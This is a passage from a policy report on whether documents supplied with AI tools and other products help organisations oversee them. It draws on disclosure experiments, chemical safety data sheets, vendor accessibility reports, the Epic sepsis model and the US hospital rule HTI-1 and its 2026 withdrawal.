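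In 2022 Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people, including analysts without expertise in machine learning, about model cards that let the reader try out the model. Such a card would suit a counsellor well, because she could enter details of an invented pupil who arrived in January and see the score. The study collected opinions and observations to guide the cards' design, but did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

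A 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong came closer to a counsellor's weekly work. Its 225 participants sorted fake reviews from real ones, classified satellite images or identified birds, with an AI system suggesting answers. Some also read short descriptions of the kinds of case the system handled well or badly. The descriptions could make the joint decisions of person and AI more accurate, because they helped people spot the system's mistakes and led them to rely on it more where it was reliable.

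This seems to conflict with Cain and Moore's result, where warnings had no effect. The results probably differ because Cabrera's participants could look at the image or the review and form their own view, whereas a student who did not know the US population had little except the suggested number. A counsellor who can check the enrolment date and talk to the pupil can also form an independent view, but one who has 60 names to review before lunch may not be able to.

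Experiments on explanations of AI decisions suggest that clearer explanations improve people's understanding more than their ability to detect problems. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain how biased models reach their results. Charts that spelled out the model's output and how strongly, and in which direction, each factor influenced it raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations. They raised people's perception that the model was biased by only 0.22 and lowered trust by 0.26. All three effects were statistically significant. The experiment did not measure whether people would have stopped using the model.

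*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examined how telling lay users about a model's limitations affected how accurate they thought the model was and how much they trusted it. Participants' knowledge of AI did not significantly predict their estimates of the model's accuracy. Trust is difficult to interpret in such studies because a warning that makes a counsellor distrust every score equally would lower trust without helping her find the pupils whom the tool has misjudged.

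### The impact assessment card

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a test of documentation for deployers. The researchers compared a conventional impact assessment report with a card that set out the same kinds of information in short phrases and tables. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each person read the card for one hypothetical supermarket system and the report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park.

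After reading each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system. Two of the researchers, who did not know which document the writer had read, rated each email from 1 to 5.

| | Email rating, report | Email rating, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
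|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Among the public, the improvement was about 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the effect that Brick and colleagues found on comprehension. Members of the public with the card also wrote better emails, on average, than compliance experts with the report. This suggests that a good format can make up for some lack of expertise, which is encouraging for a district without specialists.

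The email ratings didn't measure whether a recommendation was right, because participants could recommend or reject either system and neither answer counted as correct. The raters looked for a clear recommendation and specific points about risks and mitigations, which the card listed side by side, ready to use. The experiment therefore shows that the card helped people use information about risks that someone else had already identified. It doesn't show whether they could detect a risk missing from the card, or notice that a listed mitigation would not work in their own supermarket.

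Participants also disagreed about how much detail they needed. Of the participants from the general public, 70% preferred the card, compared with 58% of the developers and compliance experts, and some people in all three groups valued the report's depth. Bogucka and colleagues do not regard the card as a replacement for the full report. They cite a 2023 study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than longer ones but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy after reading it. A vendor might therefore hesitate to shorten its documentation even if customers would understand it better.

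### Why some documents helped and others did not

Disclosure might work when readers are comparing options, when the text names a specific problem, or when they have not yet decided.

| Experiment | Compared options? | Named a specific problem? | Decision still open? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned mortgage form | Yes | Yes | Hypothetical | Better understanding |
| Drug facts box | Yes | Yes | Hypothetical | Better understanding and choices |
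| Table instead of prose | Yes | Yes | Hypothetical | Better understanding, same choices |
| Broker payment notice | Yes | No | Hypothetical | Worse understanding and choices |
| Simplified privacy notice | No | Yes | Yes | Little or no change |
| Descriptions of AI failures | No | Yes | Yes | Better decisions |
| Impact assessment card | No | Yes | Hypothetical | Better-argued emails |

None of these explanations is enough alone. Clearer documents helped in three experiments where people compared options, but the broker notice caused harm because people were comparing loans. Naming a specific problem has the best record, although the privacy notice also named one and had almost no effect. The experiments cannot settle whether it matters that the decision is still open, because it was open in all of them, at least formally. This is a serious gap for schools, which often receive the documentation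 after signing the contract.

The results fit better with the simpler idea that a document helps when it contains a direct answer to a question its reader has. The mortgage customers had to work out which loan cost less, and the new form listed the totals. Cabrera's participants had to decide whether to believe each suggestion, and they learned from the descriptions when to be careful. People filling in a survey about their sex lives had no such question about the privacy notice, and the broker's payment seemed to answer a question about cost but did not. This explanation was formed after the results were known, and it rests on a few experiments that differ in many other ways. But if it is right, it strengthens the case for putting a warning about newcomers beside the Monday list.

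Even a large improvement in understanding would do little if the other conditions for oversight stayed the same. The earlier illustration gave a document about a 2% chance of producing oversight, assuming a 50% chance that the coordinator understood it once she had read it. If a redesign raised that 50% in the same proportion as the FTC's form raised correct answers, from 61 to 80, it would reach about 66%, and the overall chance would rise to 2.7%. If the redesign also doubled the chance that she read the document, from 30% to 60%, the overall chance would be about 5%. These experiments give little reason to assume that a redesign would make her more likely to read the document, because the researchers gave it to people who had agreed to take part.

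None of these experiments used school staff choosing a real product. The participants were mortgage customers, students, engineers, compliance experts and members of the public, and most spent a few minutes on a product they would never use. A counsellor would use the dropout tool for years, so she would have more time to notice that the new arrivals on her list seem to be doing fine. But no researcher would ask her whether anything looked wrong.

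## Safety sheets and accessibility reports passed between organisations

US employers have received compulsory chemical safety sheets since the 1980s, and many universities now ask software vendors to report whether people with disabilities can use their products. Both kinds of document go to organisations with staff, budgets and legal duties towards others, so they resemble AI instructions for use more closely than mortgage forms or privacy policies do.

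### From the chemical supplier to the worker

The US system for chemical safety sheets dates from 1983, according to *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004), in which the workplace safety agency, OSHA, reviews its own rule. A manufacturer or importer assesses the hazards of each chemical, puts a short warning on the container, and sends the employer a safety data sheet covering ingredients, health effects, first aid and protective equipment. The employer must keep the sheets where workers can consult them and train workers to handle the chemicals. A manufacturer that learns of a significant new hazard must add it to the sheet within three months.

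The label is for the worker holding the container, and OSHA kept it brief because people are less likely to read a long one. The sheet is mainly for safety officers and medical staff, who need technical detail to choose gloves or treat an injury. Training explains both and applies them to the particular workplace. For the dropout tool, the label would be a warning beside a newcomer's score, the sheet would be the instructions for use, and the training might be an hour showing counsellors which pupils the warnings concern. Article 13 of the AI Act covers the instructions and Article 26 covers part of the training, but neither requires the warning beside the score.

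An accurate safety sheet did not prevent an accident at an Alabama paper mill. The sheet for sodium hydrosulfide warned that the chemical gives off hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, when it touches acid, and that large spills should not enter drains. Some of the chemical drained into a sewer that contained sulphuric acid, and the resulting gas killed two contractors. Investigators found that the contractors lacked the training to understand the danger.

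### How accurate the sheets are

Many sheets are inaccurate. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol and colleagues, 2008) is a systematic review of 24 studies spanning more than 15 years. Most of the studies that examined accuracy found sheets that left out some of the chemicals in the product, including known carcinogens. Workers had trouble with complex language and poor layout, and workplaces underused the sheets.

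In a 1991 study for OSHA, a doctor and a toxicologist checked 150 safety sheets against standard reference works. First aid advice was complete and correct on 76% of the sheets, information on protective equipment and exposure limits on 47% each, and information on health effects on 37%. Only 11% were accurate in all four areas, although the reviewers rated only 10% as inaccurate overall. OSHA points out that such studies are small and old, and that some held sheets to a stricter standard than the law does. One of these looked at sheets from 30 manufacturers of a chemical known to cause asthma, and only half of the sheets mentioned asthma. Some of the others used phrases such as "allergic respiratory sensitization", which OSHA accepts. A sheet can therefore satisfy OSHA without making a worker aware that the product could cause asthma.

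Some safety sheets contained errors because nobody had to run the tests that would have revealed them. A university researcher spilled a few drops of dimethylmercury on her latex gloves, the kind the sheet recommended, and died ten months later. A laboratory then found that the chemical passes through latex almost instantly. No rule had required the manufacturer to test gloves, just as Colorado's new act does not require a vendor to compare newcomers with other pupils. OSHA also attributes errors to uneven expertise among the people who write the sheets. Large manufacturers often employ specialists to write them, while smaller ones may hire a consultant or write their own.

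European inspections suggest that safety sheets have improved somewhat. Inspectors found defects in about half of the 4,500 sheets they examined in 2011 and 2012, according to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2019). In a later project covering more than 2,500 sheets, 35% broke the rules, according to an agency statement reproduced in Textination's *ECHA: Compliance of safety data sheets*. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two projects applied different requirements and the second figure includes sheets that suppliers never provided.

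### What standard headings and pictograms changed

At first, US manufacturers could arrange a safety sheet however they liked. The Globally Harmonized System, which the United Nations adopted in 2002, set 16 headings in a fixed order and put the information for workers and emergency crews near the front. It also standardised the pictograms on labels, such as a skull and crossbones, and the phrases, such as "Fatal if swallowed". OSHA made the format compulsory in 2012.

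Standardisation probably makes the documents easier to use. In another 1991 study for OSHA, 91 workers understood about two-thirds of the safety information on ordinary sheets. They did best with simple procedures, such as first aid, and worst with technical descriptions of effects on particular organs. Eighteen of them also read a short card made up of standard phrases, and their average score was 6% to 23% higher than on the sheets. But eighteen is a very small group, and Ho (2024) still describes many sheets as dense and technical.

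Standard headings did not make the contents correct. European sheets already had 16 standard headings when inspectors found defects in half of them. Nanomaterials can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, but *NanoSafe III* explains that suppliers often reuse the bulk material's sheet unchanged. It cites a study of 67 nanomaterial sheets that rated 36% unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable. A vendor could likewise fill in every heading of a standard AI template with facts about the language model it licenses and leave out the predictor.

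### Small employers and large ones

In 1990 and 1991 the US Congress's audit office (GAO) surveyed employers in manufacturing, construction and personal services. The table combines results from two GAO reports, *OSHA Action Needed to Improve Compliance With Hazard Communication Standard* (1991) and *Employers' Experiences in Complying With the Hazard Communication Standard* (1992).

| | Fewer than 20 employees | 500 or more employees |
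|---|---|---|
| Broke key requirements of the rule | 58% | 20% |
| Had little or no awareness of the rule | 29% | 2% |
| Had no contact with OSHA | 45% | 7% |
| Thought the rule benefited workers (compliant employers only) | 45% | 67% |
| Number of sheets held (compliant employers only) | Half had 8 or fewer | Half had 250 or more |

Small employers were much less likely to know that the system existed, though neither report measured how often anyone opened a sheet. The small employers that complied found the paperwork manageable because they had few sheets to file. Training was harder, and almost 80% of them reported problems with it, most often a lack of expertise or sheets too complex to teach from. The school district, with its one IT coordinator, probably resembles these small firms when it comes to software.

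About 30% of compliant employers said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a safer one because of something they read on a safety sheet. This is some of the best evidence that organisations act on suppliers' documents, but it is self-reported and excludes employers that broke the rules. About half of all employers said they had received no sheets.

ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) provides more recent evidence from inspections of 898 companies in 29 European countries in 2017. For certain hazardous chemicals, EU law requires an extended sheet, with an annex on how to use the chemical safely in specific tasks. Of the 519 companies inspected as users of chemicals, 24% had not received one. Among those, 92% had not asked the supplier why. Nearly all of them had an ordinary sheet, so many may not have realised that anything was missing. A school that receives a vendor's user guide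 could similarly fail to notice that it has no instructions for use in the legal sense.

About three-quarters of the companies that had the extended sheet had put its safety measures in place unchanged, and the rest had adapted them. But the measures were often doubtful. ECHA examined 50 of the suppliers' underlying safety reports and found serious problems, including wrong estimates of exposure. For 63% of the reports that inspectors checked, the supplier had copied the instructions for customers directly from the report, including any errors, so customers who followed the instructions carefully would repeat those errors.

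Of the companies that mixed or distributed chemicals, 43% had identified a use that their supplier's document did not cover, and 70% of those had not told the supplier. If school districts behave the same way, an AI vendor may never hear that its instructions don't mention pupils who arrive mid-year.

### What software vendors report about accessibility

Accessibility reports are closer still to AI documentation, because software vendors write them and schools and universities receive them. The vendor fills in a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, to produce an accessibility conformance report. *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) examined a version that lists 16 requirements from the US government's standard for web products, such as giving images text descriptions that screen-reading software can read aloud. For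 each requirement, the vendor states whether the product complies fully, partly or not at all, or that the requirement does not apply, and can add an explanation.

DeLancey, a librarian at Western Kentucky University, collected accessibility reports on 17 library products and compared them with automated scans of three pages from each product. The scans could test 189 of the 272 statements in the reports, and 37 of those 189 (19.6%) were wrong. Only one report had no discrepancies. Nine vendors claimed full compliance on image descriptions, but the scans found problems with image descriptions in 14 of the 17 products, so at least six of the nine vendors were mistaken.

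Almost half of the vendors with video or audio admitted that it did not comply at all. Some of the errors look more like ignorance than deceit. One vendor, asked whether users could skip repeated menus, replied that its pages could be bookmarked. Another wrote that its forms "should" work with assistive technology, but gave no sign that anyone had tested them. No requirement on the reporting form clearly covered PDFs, the format in which many of these products deliver articles, and 12 of the 17 vendors did not mention them.

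Getting the reports took persistence. One vendor had already published its report, and nine others sent theirs within a week. Another took nine months, and one had still sent nothing after ten months. One vendor forbade the library to scan its product, although the licence contained no such ban and the university was legally liable for the product's accessibility.

DeLancey planned to send the results to the vendors and ask for details or a timetable for repairs. The University of Washington does more before it buys or renews a database. According to UW Libraries' *Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing*, staff try to operate the database with only a keyboard, score the vendor's report, negotiate accessibility terms for the contract and look for existing tests by others. They treat the report as a set of claims, many of which they can check before signing. A district could likewise test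 the dropout tool on an invented newcomer, though this would not reveal the tool's overall error rate.

### Organisations compared with consumers

No study here gave the same document to organisations and to consumers. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* discusses workers and consumers separately, as very different populations, and found fewer than ten studies of what either group remembers. Organisations seem much more likely than consumers to open a document and act on it. Among compliant employers, 30% reported replacing a chemical, while only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened a software licence. Even if some employers overstated this, the difference is very large.

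Workers in OSHA's study scored about as well on safety sheets as mortgage customers did on the old loan forms. The tests were too different to rank the two groups, but neither result suggests that reading a technical document at work makes it easier to understand. At one research laboratory, even trained staff who spoke English as their first language understood only two-thirds of the information.

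Experts don't always use safety sheets either. *Beryllium10*, which describes a tool for summarising the sheets, reports from its developers' experience that even experienced researchers neglect to read up on the dangers. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Hazardous Chemical Exposure Control System*, a South Korean semiconductor company with its own safety team had some sheets that were out of date or did not match its list of chemicals. Four poison control centres surveyed for OSHA generally used the sheets only for their lists of ingredients, and often found even those incomplete.

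The organisations' advantage therefore probably comes more from routines and duties than from skill at reading. An employer has more reason than a shopper to open the sheet, because it must keep a file, train staff and expect an inspector. But these studies cannot separate the effects of training, the sheets and inspections, and enforcement has been mild. In the 2003 fiscal year OSHA issued over 7,000 citations under the rule and more than $1.3 million in penalties, or roughly $190 per citation. Most of the citations did not concern accuracy. In the European inspections of 2017, 69% of the enforcement measures were advice and 4% were fines. Penalties also have little influence on employers that have never heard of the rule, which is why OSHA concluded from the GAO surveys that it needed to do more outreach.

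### Stable chemicals and changing models

A pure chemical has the same hazards in every workplace and every year. Once a supplier corrects the safety sheet for acetone, it stays correct unless researchers learn something new, and an outsider can check it against a reference book. No reference book lists the error rates of dropout predictors. The mistakes a predictor makes depend on each district's records and on how counsellors use the scores, and can change suddenly after an update.

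Chemical safety sheets have failed where the hazard depended on circumstances. At a factory in New Jersey, water got into a blender full of chemicals that react with it. One ingredient's sheet recommended large amounts of water for a fire, while another's prohibited it. The explosion killed five workers, and OSHA warned employers that sheets for raw materials may not cover the dangers of mixing them. At an Indiana steelworks, the sheet for a liquid that collects in gas pipes did not list flammability as a hazard, because the liquid normally does not burn. After a fire killed two workers, investigators tested a sample and found it highly flammable. A predictor connected to a district's attendance system and a licensed language model is more like these mixtures than like acetone, so AI documentation will probably be harder to get right than safety sheets have been.

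Harm from an AI tool can also be harder to see. A worker with a chemical burn knows something went wrong, and so does a blind student who can't open an article, but a pupil with an inflated risk score may never learn that the score exists. However, a software vendor who discovers a flaw can put a warning on every customer's screen the same day, whereas a chemical supplier cannot relabel drums it has already delivered.

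## The US hospital rule of 2025 and its withdrawal in 2026

US hospitals already receive documents much like the instructions that European schools will get from December 2027. Since 1 January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required developers of certified health record software to show users 31 items of information, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply with the software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule, will withdraw this requirement on 28 December 2026, partly because it found no public evidence that anyone used the information.

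The US hospital rule is the closest thing so far to a real test of compulsory AI documentation. Hospitals should have found the documentation easier to use than schools would, because most have far more technical staff than a district with one IT coordinator. They also had a strong reason to use it, since a bad prediction can kill a patient.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly if doctors treat it late. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record software, built a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of developing it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which Epic had trained on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In its documentation, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen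 patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Across 38,455 hospital stays, the AUC was only 0.63. The table shows how the model would have sorted those stays with an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

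| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

In one study, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model.

A later Michigan study (Kamran et al., 2024) suggests one reason why a developer's figures can look better than a hospital's experience. When the researchers counted scores from a patient's whole stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time (an AUC of 0.87). The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, so the model may have been detecting signs of that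 suspicion in the record. A developer could therefore truthfully report a high AUC for a model that rarely gives doctors new information.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. A university hospital can do that, but a small rural hospital may have no one with the skills and would have to rely on whatever documentation Epic provided.

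Epic gave its customers documentation, but it was incomplete. In 2022, Stanford researchers compared the documents for 12 of Epic's models with published reporting guidelines and found that the typical document covered 39% of the applicable items.

### The 31 source attributes

Federal officials had required some documentation long before HTI-1. ONC's 2012 requirements for decision support included showing the source or citation behind the advice (ASTP/ONC, 2025, as the office was then called). In HTI-1, a final rule published on 9 January 2024, ONC extended the idea to tools that learn from data (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, so the rule reached almost the whole market.

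The 31 attributes fall into nine groups. *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels*, published in 2020 by Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University, includes an example of a completed label, for Duke's own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. The label is four years older than HTI-1, so it doesn't match the rule exactly.

| Group, with number of attributes | What the developer must describe | Duke's label |
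|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | Who built the tool, who paid for it, what it produces | Built by the Duke Institute for Health Innovation; gives the probability of sepsis within four hours |
| Purpose (4) | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Picks out adults in Duke's emergency department for further assessment; does not diagnose |
| Uses to avoid (2) | Unsuitable tasks and patients; known risks and limits | Not for intensive care, or after a first episode of sepsis, without further evaluation |
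| Development (4) | How the developer selected training data, whom they represent, which personal characteristics the tool uses | Duke patients, October 2014 to December 2015; demographics, test results, vital signs and medication |
| Fairness (2) | Steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias | No section on this |
| External validation (4) | Who tested the tool elsewhere, on whom and how | Mainly evaluated at Duke; not for use elsewhere without further evaluation |
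| Performance (5) | Measures of validity and fairness; studies of effects on patients | Results of tests at Duke |
| Monitoring (4) | How the developer checks the tool over time; results on local data | Stop using it if staff raise concerns or the data change greatly |
| Updates (2) | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems | Version number and date of last update |

Some of these warnings would be easy to follow. A nurse in intensive care who reads Duke's label knows not to rely on the score, and a hospital in another state knows to test the model first. Michigan's doctors would have learned less from a label on Epic's model. An accurate label would have listed three health systems, old training data and an AUC of about 0.8. A careful reader might have become suspicious, but she could not have learned from the label that the AUC at her hospital was 0.63.

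Other information helps only readers who see what it implies. California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter opposing the rule's withdrawal, describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It treated past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. HTI-1 would have required the label to describe the output, perhaps as "predicted cost", which would have been accurate but which many readers would have passed over. Researchers found the problem in 2019 by comparing the scores with patients' actual health.

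HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the software had to offer the information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. For some attributes, including those on external validation, a developer could state that the information was not available. HTI-1 went further than Colorado's new law, but a developer could comply without testing its tool at a second hospital.

The duty also covered only tools that developers supplied as part of their certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that added another company's model might have had no attributes for it. ONC considered requiring the software to show when attributes were missing, but Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes its decision not to.

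Developers of certified software also had to analyse their tools' risks, such as bias or unreliable predictions, take steps to reduce them and publish a summary. This part of HTI-1 could have improved the tools through the telltale heart effect, even if no hospital read the summary.

### ONC's case for repeal

On 29 December 2025, three days before the duty's first anniversary, ONC proposed ending both requirements as part of a much larger proposal, HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary of the proposal, lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. These changes include fully removing what the summary calls the AI "model card" requirements.

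The California letter quotes and answers ONC's four main reasons:

- Most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the information. ONC had found "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed even one source attribute.
- The benefits that ONC had predicted in 2024 had not appeared. It knew of no research showing that the attributes had improved how healthcare organisations evaluated or used AI.
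- Companies selling similar AI outside the certification programme had no such duty. Developers inside it told ONC that this was "unacceptable".
- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

ONC's certification guide, *Decision support interventions* (2024), helps explain the phrase about recording and changing attributes. Under the regulation, hospitals can give a limited set of users, chosen by role, control over decision support. HTI-1 also let these users add to or edit the source attributes, for example to record how a tool had performed locally. ONC was therefore reporting no public sign that users were reading the attributes or, more ambitiously, that hospitals were building their own records of each tool.

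ONC was probably right about busy clinicians. Doctors often prefer a summary or a colleague's advice to an official drug label, and an AI label is harder to use because it relies on terms from statistics and machine learning. But ONC also had political motives for the proposal. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ties the changes to presidential orders on deregulation, and Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited both the White House's stance on AI and the lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. Because ONC had instructions to cut rules, it had little reason to wait for better evidence.

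### The intended readers

Opponents replied that ONC had looked for the wrong readers. AMIA, an association of more than 6,000 health informatics professionals, wrote in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) that the information was generally meant for the people who evaluate AI for a whole health system, not for a doctor deciding how to treat one patient. It added that health systems ask vendors for model cards when they consider buying a tool and use them to decide what guidance to give staff.

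This division of labour makes sense. If a committee reads that a sepsis model is unsuitable for intensive care, it can have the IT department switch off the alerts there, and no nurse needs to open the label. The committee meets the reading and understanding conditions for everyone. In a school, the equivalent would be one person who reads about the newcomer flaw and hides recent arrivals' scores before any counsellor sees them. However, the argument doesn't fully answer ONC, whose statement also covered administrators.

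California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more direct knowledge of what hospitals lacked, from an inquiry his office began in August 2022 into how healthcare providers deal with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals told his office that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models, because vendors treated the details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias or made it worse.

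The letter does not say how many hospitals answered, and the inquiry began more than two years before the first compulsory labels appeared. It is good evidence that hospitals lacked information they needed and that a buyer without it tends to take the vendor's word, but it is not evidence that hospitals used the information once they got it. A label also comes from the vendor, so a hospital that only reads the label is still relying on the vendor's assurance, though a more specific one that others can check. The letter mentions a 2024 settlement between Texas and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products.

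Supporters also cited surveys. In a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, about 90% of the over 150 members who responded rated transparency about AI as important. In an American Medical Association survey that AMIA cites, 78% of doctors considered information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored useful, and 72% considered validation data useful. But people who call such information useful may never look at it.

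CHAI had also designed its own model card. The California letter reports that CHAI introduced the cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. This is better evidence than a survey could provide that large organisations were willing to adopt a label, but the letter gives no example of how any of them used the cards.

Doctors among AMIA's members had repeatedly told it that they would not trust an AI tool unless they could at least find out how its developer had trained it. AMIA acknowledged that they might not always look, but said they would be more likely to distrust a tool that offered no such information. If so, a label can increase trust even when nobody reads it, which is useful if the developer has been careful but dangerous if each reader assumes that somebody else has checked.

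### The final rule

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. Most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the labels are still compulsory until then.

The office had listened to some of its critics. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, and Landi (2026) describes the result as significantly scaled back in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention model cards.

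ONC made no concessions on AI documentation. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC removed the duties to display source attributes, manage each tool's risks, and keep the attributes and risk management up to date. Certified software must still support predictive tools.

According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of the comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, and some argued that the labels' real readers were purchasing, governance and safety teams. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but went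 ahead with the withdrawal.

The financial case for repeal is hard to judge because the government's estimate covers all the changes in HTI-5, including 13 or more that have nothing to do with AI. The government expects the changes together to save $108.1 million a year, which is worth about $1.55 billion at the 7% discount rate it used if the savings continue forever. AMIA pointed out that developers had already paid to build the labels, so repeal saves only the cost of maintaining them.

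ONC's point about other regulators is also weaker than it sounds. Many decision tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, and AMIA noted that new FDA guidance had just narrowed that review further. The discrimination rule, Section 1557, requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs. Source attributes included this information. US hospitals will soon have a duty to investigate their tools without a federal right to the documents, whereas Colorado will require developers to hand over documents that deployers have no duty to study.

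Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the next contract, which a big hospital can do, but a small one has less bargaining power. AMIA warned that developers could charge extra for features that certification used to guarantee, at prices smaller providers might not be able to afford. Developers could do the same with documentation.

### How much the missing evidence proves

ONC's statement about the single doctor, nurse or administrator is weaker than it sounds, because it concerned public evidence, which had few ways to appear. The labels had existed for less than a year. A hospital committee that rejects a tool after reading its label has no reason to announce it, and a researcher who started studying the labels in early 2025 might still have been waiting for publication when ONC wrote its proposal.

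Suppose that someone in January 2025 thought there was a 50% chance that hospital committees would use the labels regularly. Suppose also that regular use had a 10% chance of producing published evidence within a year. When no evidence appears, the probability of regular use falls only to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

If regular use had been 90% likely to leave public evidence, the same lack of evidence would have reduced the probability to about 9%. These figures are illustrative, but the first case seems much closer to what happened.

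Usage logs could have settled much of this, because record software can count how often anyone opens a page. HTI-1 set up a separate scheme in which developers report how customers use certified software, covering, for example, patients' access to their records and the exchange of immunisation data, but none of its measures counted views of source attributes. ONC cited no logs in its statement, and neither California nor AMIA produced any. AMIA asked ONC how it had searched for evidence and what monitoring had led it to conclude that the requirements were ineffective.

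Low view counts would not have been conclusive either. If one committee member opens a label, downloads it and has the IT department restrict the tool, the log records a single view in a hospital with thousands of staff. Researchers would have learned more by asking committees which tools they had rejected, restricted or tested because of something on a label.

The supporters' evidence has a similar gap. By February 2026 the labels had been available for nearly 14 months, yet neither California's nor AMIA's letter, in discussing model cards, names a hospital that turned down a tool, changed a tool's settings or found a fault because of a source attribute. This doesn't show that it never happened, but it is stronger evidence than a lack of journal articles, because both supporters had good reason to look for examples and report them.

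### Which hospitals check their tools

Two national surveys from before the duty took effect measured how many hospitals tested predictive tools themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the supplier of their record software. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system, had higher operating margins or built some of their own models were more likely to have run these tests.

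ONC's own analysis of the next year's survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The increase in evaluation since 2023 is large for a single year, but part of it may come from differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals that had tested only some of their models. The figures are also self-reported, and "evaluating" could range from a study like Michigan's to a meeting with the vendor.

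Both surveys found that resources matter. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones, and small and rural hospitals lagged in both using and evaluating it. A hospital that cannot test a model on its own patients depends most on the developer's description of it, but is also less likely to have a committee that would read that description. AMIA's argument about the intended readers is therefore strongest for hospitals that have such committees and can test models themselves, and these hospitals need the labels least.

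The school district is even less able to evaluate its tool. It has no AI committee, and even if it hired a data scientist, there would be few cases to study. Michigan had 2,552 cases of sepsis on which to test Epic's model. If the dropout tool catches 80% of future dropouts, the district would need to follow about 60 of them to confirm that figure to within ten percentage points. The district has about that many dropouts among all its pupils, but perhaps only one a year among those who arrive mid-year, so confirming the figure for that group would take about 60 years.

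## Surveys and case reports from schools

The surveys described here asked whether school districts have the staff, training and procedures to check a product, but not how often they read the documents that AI vendors send them. Districts without these resources are unlikely to read the documents carefully, but having the resources doesn't guarantee that they will. Four well-known failures in schools show who had the relevant information and who found the problem.

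### Staff and procedures for checking products

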